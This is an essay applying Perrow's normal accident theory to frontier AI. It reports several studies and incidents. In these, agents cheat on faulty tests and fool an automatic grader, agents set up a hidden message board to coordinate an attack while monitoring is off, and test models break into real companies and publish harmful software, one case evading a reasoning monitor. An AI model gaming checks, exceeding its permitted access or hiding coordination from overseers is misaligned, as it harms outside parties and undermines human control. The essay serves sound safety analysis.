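Bianchi and colleagues supported their claim that AI is highly complex partly by pointing out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. A parameter count measures size, and a network with random weights has exactly as many parameters and connections as it does after training, although only the trained network can translate a sentence or give dangerous advice. Sammarco's measure for the light controller would not help much in distinguishing the two either, because it counts paths between parts, which training does not change.

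A model's interactive complexity cannot be inferred from its parameter count. Li and colleagues found a large difference in behaviour between models of the same size when they rewrote the same training material in different formats. A question about musical taste, for instance, became a request for a small program that returned the answer. On average, the versions written as code produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment than those written as ordinary questions and answers. Size may still matter, since the two models that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently misaligned were among the largest they tested.

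Whether frontier AI counts as having complex interactions also depends on how an analyst divides the system into parts. Someone who treats a model as one component will find few interactions and will see any bad answer as a component failure. Kroll and colleagues object that this only seems to reduce the interactions, because the one component contains a vast array of parts, inputs and human decisions. Treating every weight as a part is not much better, because Perrow's accidents begin when parts fail, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a single weight to fail.

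Williams and Yampolskiy recommend repeating the analysis with different boundaries. If an AI controls a valve in a chemical plant, an analyst could say that it affects an electrical signal, the valve, the flow of liquid or the reaction further along, and each choice reveals different dangers.

For frontier models, it is probably most useful to treat the whole process of building and running them as the system. People chose the reward signals, data sets, tests and standing instructions for a purpose, so it makes sense to ask whether these parts interact as planned. In the sycophancy and Google cases, they did not. Claims about complex interactions among the weights are harder to test, because nobody planned what each weight would do.

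### Whether complexity is in the system or the observer

Perrow held that designers can make many systems more linear, so a system's place on his chart can change. Williams and Yampolskiy go further and call the difference between linear and complex interactions "ultimately subjective", because a process that baffles a beginner may seem linear to someone with experience.

The history of control systems includes a good example of behaviour that an operator would have found incomprehensible without knowing its cause. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built controllers that adjusted themselves to the plant they were running. Some worked steadily for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled down again. During the calm periods, the signals varied too little for the controller to estimate the plant's properties correctly, so its estimates drifted until it became unstable. The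 oscillations then gave it enough information to correct itself. Once engineers understood the cause, they could reduce the oscillations, although some of the remedies were more complex controllers with problems of their own.

"Subjective" is a little too strong, because whether particular operators can follow an interaction with their instruments is a factual question. Sammarco tested something close to it with his volunteers. The answer can change as people learn more, as it did with the reformer. Interpretability research, which studies how networks work inside, might change it in the same way for AI.

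Li and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that it could. They studied emergent misalignment in six open-weight models, using 12 combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the internal activity that each training example produced and averaged it. They also recorded the activity for 822 test prompts and measured each prompt's distance from the training average as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two. The distance is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

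So a result that surprised its discoverers in 2025 was partly predictable a year later. But Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of prompts and showed results from the layer of each network that predicted best. Both choices probably make the pattern look stronger than it would be for a single prompt. Their method also predicts which prompts will get the worst responses when researchers already know the training data is harmful, so someone still had to discover that training on bad code could affect advice about everyday life.

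Researchers disagree about whether these models share a common mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between words, by how much they seemed to contribute to misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked locations recurred in every fine-tuned model, which suggests that there may be a common place to look for a mechanism. But Rao and colleagues found that internal signs earlier studies had linked to misalignment did not consistently match the models' behaviour.

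Li and colleagues also tested a proposed remedy. Earlier researchers had found that removing a pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment could reduce it. In one model, the patterns produced by training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code pattern from the model trained on medical advice made its misalignment worse. Babcock & Wilcox had a similar problem with its new instructions after Three Mile Island.

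Interpretability has therefore made one kind of interaction more linear for specialists who have the model's internals, its training data and time to study both. Domingues and colleagues still call the reason for such broad effects an open question. An explanation that works for one version of a model also may not work for the next, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training.

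## Tight coupling and whether AI incidents are system accidents

The accidents Perrow predicted require tight coupling as well as complex interactions. A loosely coupled system, such as a university, can usually absorb unexpected interactions. A system can also become more or less tightly coupled while it does the same job. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes became practical. How tightly an AI model is coupled therefore depends largely on what its outputs are connected to and how soon they take effect.

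### Speed, networks and competition

The legal scholar Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* that even narrow AI, built for one task or a few, can be both complex and tightly coupled. Nobody can prove in advance how a trained neural network will behave, and testers cannot simulate every situation it will meet. Operators may not recognize a near miss, so they lose the chance to learn from it. Coupling is tight where AI systems are connected to large networks or act very fast, as in automated trading. A human supervisor may then be too slow to stop an error.

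Competition makes this worse because it gives rivals reason to react faster than each other, feed each other's systems misleading data, and deploy barely tested systems. Maas feared that competing military systems could escalate a conflict unexpectedly, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes.

He also described an important exception. An algorithm that advises courts on prison sentences may be badly biased, but courts act on its advice slowly, so staff have some time to spot errors or check the results for statistical oddities. The slow human organisation between the algorithm's output and its effect loosens the coupling, whether or not anyone intended it as a safety measure.

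Maas's argument is largely an analogy with nuclear weapons and air defence, and he calls his recommendations speculative. His claim that large cascading errors are inevitable is stronger than the analogy can support. But the exception he described has become narrower since 2018, because an agent can take a long series of actions without anyone approving each one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that people will have fewer opportunities for direct oversight as they delegate decisions to networks of agents. Bianchi and colleagues had expected models to be connected directly in this way.

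Unlike the equipment in a chemical plant, agents can also create new connections that nobody planned. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board during a test in 2026 and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests. It cleared the board once without detecting it, and the agents later set it up again.

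### One model in two uses

Williams and Yampolskiy offer a simple table for combining coupling with interaction. They adapted it from earlier work on Perrow's theory.

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | High risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

Williams and Yampolskiy also ask whether people could step in before harm occurs. This depends on the delay before an output takes effect, how well people can observe the system, how attentive they are, and how easily they can correct a fault. Perrow would count the delay as part of coupling, but they rate it separately and define coupling by the number and strength of connections.

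Suppose a company uses one model in two ways. In the first, the model answers questions and a person reads the answers. In the second, it runs as an agent that can change a live system, such as a customer database. The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from Williams and Yampolskiy.

| | Chat assistant | Agent on a live system |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before effect | Minutes or longer | Seconds |
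| Observability (0–5) | 1 | 1 |
| Human attention | Every answer | Occasional checks |
| Correctability (0–5) | 5 | 2 |
| Interactions | Complex | Complex |
| Coupling | Low | High |
| Risk of a system accident | Medium | Catastrophic |

Both columns have the same model and complexity rating, so the change from medium to catastrophic risk comes entirely from coupling. If a person had to approve each of the agent's changes, its coupling might fall to medium and its risk from catastrophic to high. If the agent still acted directly but its interactions were linear, its risk would be medium, the same as that of the chat assistant with complex interactions.

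The low rating for the chat assistant applies to a single conversation. When a company changes the model behind all its conversations, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update, the change can affect many people at once.

The table is useful for comparing designs, but it shouldn't be read as a measurement. Williams and Yampolskiy describe its results as the risk of a system accident in one place and as the severity of the accident in another. A dam gets a medium rating, although Perrow thought dams mostly have component failure accidents.

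People who rate a system in advance can also miss an unusual interaction that matters. In a worked example, Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage. A similar robot later became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed help from paramedics.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Connecting agents to each other can change how they behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each of which included a faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could accept the failure, report the test, or break its instructions by writing code that cheated to pass.

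In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams shared a record of earlier submissions, and 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in it then cheated too. When the record contained only honest work, 4 per cent cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked for five rounds and could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours beyond the planted one, so this comparison alone does not prove exposure caused the cheating. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that it did.

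Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected. The record still showed other agents a method that worked. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In the networks, these warnings held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when the honest agents stayed silent.

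This is coupling in the broad sense that one part affects another, but it isn't clearly tight coupling in Perrow's sense, as when a pump stops and the pipe after it gets no water. More than half of the agents with a cheating neighbour still followed the rule, and on a second problem all 3,055 agents in the networks followed it. Which model the agents ran on also mattered as much as how they were connected. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they could see an accepted cheat. In Perrow's terms, the shared record looks more like a common-mode connection, because agents used it both to store work and to judge what was acceptable.

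Tightness also depends on how quickly the behaviour spreads, which Vaid measured in rounds rather than minutes. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives times in minutes for a Google DeepMind experiment in which a hundred agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 in 57 minutes when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and over the next 27 minutes the agents got the other 34 problems marked as solved. The score rose by one problem about every 48 seconds, compared with every 92 seconds before, so anyone watching only the score would have seen good progress. Twenty-seven minutes is long enough for a person to intervene, but only if they realise that something is wrong.

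Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results show that cheating can spread between agents, but not how often it starts or spreads in ordinary use.

### The 2026 cybersecurity-test incidents

Several incidents in 2026 caused real damage and make a better test of Perrow's categories. In September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find information hidden on a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, a model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In another, a model published harmful software in a public repository,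 and 15 real systems installed it.

Several things had gone wrong in the first three cases, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company and the partner that built the tests had misunderstood each other about internet access. Neither checked the connection carefully beforehand or monitored the runs in real time. The instructions did not limit where a model could search. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions, which the company had deliberately left off to measure what the models could do.

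These incidents are arguably system accidents. Telling the models that there was no internet made the open connection more dangerous, because in their written reasoning they often treated real machines as part of the exercise. Anthropic had seen milder forms of this biased reasoning before, along with recklessness in pursuing a task. But it had never run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits.

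The same reasoning could also defeat a safeguard. Anthropic later tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and found that it would have missed the harmful software case because the reasoning led it to conclude that the setting was simulated. This resembles a common-mode failure, since the biased reasoning accompanied the harmful actions and was also the monitor's evidence about them. Other monitors that Anthropic tested would have caught the behaviour.

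It is simpler to read the incidents as component failures. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The models had been instructed to break into a machine and had an open route to real ones, so it is not very surprising that they attacked real machines successfully.

There was also plenty of time to intervene, since each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found the first three cases in July, about three months after the earliest of them, and found the fourth, from January, in August. The two affected organisations it had reached by its July report had not noticed anything. Nobody was watching, whereas people at Three Mile Island watched closely but could not understand what they saw. Coupling was tight only at some points, such as when real systems automatically installed the harmful software during the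 hour or so it was available.

The incident seems better described as a component failure than as a system accident. Leaving a hacking test connected to the internet without checking is a large, avoidable mistake, like those that led Perrow to exclude Bhopal and Chernobyl from the category of system accidents. The classification is less clear by the standard he applied to Three Mile Island, where he treated similar lapses as background.

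Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents between July and September, but the change does not settle this question. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it said it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. When its researchers replayed parts of the harmful-software case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the model's behaviour was one of the failures, but the open connection was still preventable.

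Perrow's theory covers operators who pursue goals, but not technical parts that do. In *Accidents, Normal*, he explains that serious system accidents are rare because everything must come together in just the right way. His explanation is less reassuring when a part keeps searching for ways to reach its goal. After one of Anthropic's models failed to reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and eventually broke into one company's application. It stopped when its reasoning identified the target as real, but in most of Anthropic's replays it continued.

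Williams and Yampolskiy come closer to addressing this problem. They recommend security measures that treat goal-seeking AI as "a weak human adversary", though "weak" now seems outdated.

### Accidents without a failed part

Both readings of the Claude incidents begin with something failing. Dulac and colleagues say Perrow left out accidents in which every part works as intended, and these can happen with AI too.

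Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, give an example from customer service. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company lets each of its agents give a customer up to $50 in compensation, but allows only $100 in total. If the support, billing and retention agents each give the same customer $40, every payment is within the agent's own limit, but the total is $120. Ma and colleagues built simulated workplaces to study problems like this, and found that agents' locally reasonable actions repeatedly broke organisation-wide rules.

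They could also use the records to find which connection between agents had allowed the violation and change the workflow there. So an accident with no failed part need not be hard to understand. The compensation problem is almost linear once somebody adds up the payments, but no agent had that job. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the same engineering tradition as Dulac and colleagues and sets out seven lessons for preventing harm from AI systems.

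Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. They agree that redundancy, meaning spare parts and extra safety devices, adds complexity and can cause accidents. AWS's duplicate Enactors are a recent example. But Dulac and colleagues say Perrow considered no other engineering remedy. Designers can also replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary connections, or fit interlocks that physically prevent a dangerous step. Some measures, such as lifeboats on a ship, don't require anyone to foresee what will cause the accident.

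The best example Dulac and colleagues give is air traffic control. Other researchers had offered it as proof that a complex, tightly coupled system can be very safe, but Dulac and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. The designers divided the airspace into sectors with carefully limited handovers, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct mistakes in time.

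Perrow has a good reply in his later work. *Accidents, Normal* recommends abandoning or sharply scaling back the most dangerous systems, or completely redesigning them to be more linear and loosely coupled. He even says that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become less so. His pessimism was largely about whether anyone would pay for the changes. He notes that Canadian nuclear reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. Dulac and colleagues accept that companies build complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more and work more efficiently. The two sides are closer on engineering than they first appear, and differ more about what organisations are likely to do.

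### Central and local control

Perrow's other argument is harder to answer. He thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to have both the centralised control that tight coupling requires and the decentralised control that complex interactions require. Control of a tightly coupled system has to be centralised because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But when interactions are complex, only people close to the work can make sense of small, unexpected failures.

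This creates a problem for one of Williams and Yampolskiy's rules. They recommend reducing complexity around the AI and adding centralised control if a system's risk is medium or higher. But they also say that centralisation reduces complexity while increasing coupling. In their table, a system with complex interactions and medium coupling is high risk, and it remains high risk if central control makes its interactions moderate and its coupling high.

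Companies that run many agents face a version of the same dilemma. A central controller can stop thousands of agents at once, but its operators cannot follow what each agent is doing. Someone reviewing a single agent may understand its work well and still miss a problem such as the compensation total.

Researchers who study unusually reliable organisations have suggested solving this by letting local staff make decisions but giving everyone the same strong safety culture. Training every agent in the same way might have a similar effect, but it would also give them the same weaknesses. Anderson warns that when one copy of a model begins to misbehave in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same, and recommends always using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family.

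### What decoupling would cost

For AI, simplifying could mean giving an agent one job and only the tools and permissions it needs. Decoupling could mean delaying its actions, limiting what it can change, and restricting what it receives from other agents. Maas also suggested limiting a system's autonomy or speed outside the setting its designers intended, and using a variety of AI systems so that one flaw does not affect all of them.

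Each of these gives up something people wanted from the technology. In Vaid's teams of 256, only 2 of 159 agents cheated when the shared record was empty. But agents with an empty record cannot build on each other's work, which is much of the reason for putting them in a team. Using several kinds of model limits shared failures, but gives operators more kinds of behaviour to understand.

Human approval is the most obvious buffer, but it slows an agent down and works only while people pay attention. Maas points to Patriot crews in 2003 who trusted their system's judgement and authorised attacks on friendly aircraft. He warns that a human supervisor may end up mainly as someone to blame. The long Claude runs show that delay doesn't help unless someone uses it to check what the model is doing.

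Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a non-AI backup wherever people cannot easily correct a fault or take the system offline. The backup costs money to maintain and, as another form of redundancy, has the drawbacks Perrow described. A human backup may also lose the necessary skills while the AI does the work.

Isolating dangerous tests is probably the easiest of these measures, and the Claude incidents are a strong reason to do it. Even so, Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to a test against the risks. A model in a sealed environment cannot harm outside systems, but its developers may learn less about what it would do when connected to them.
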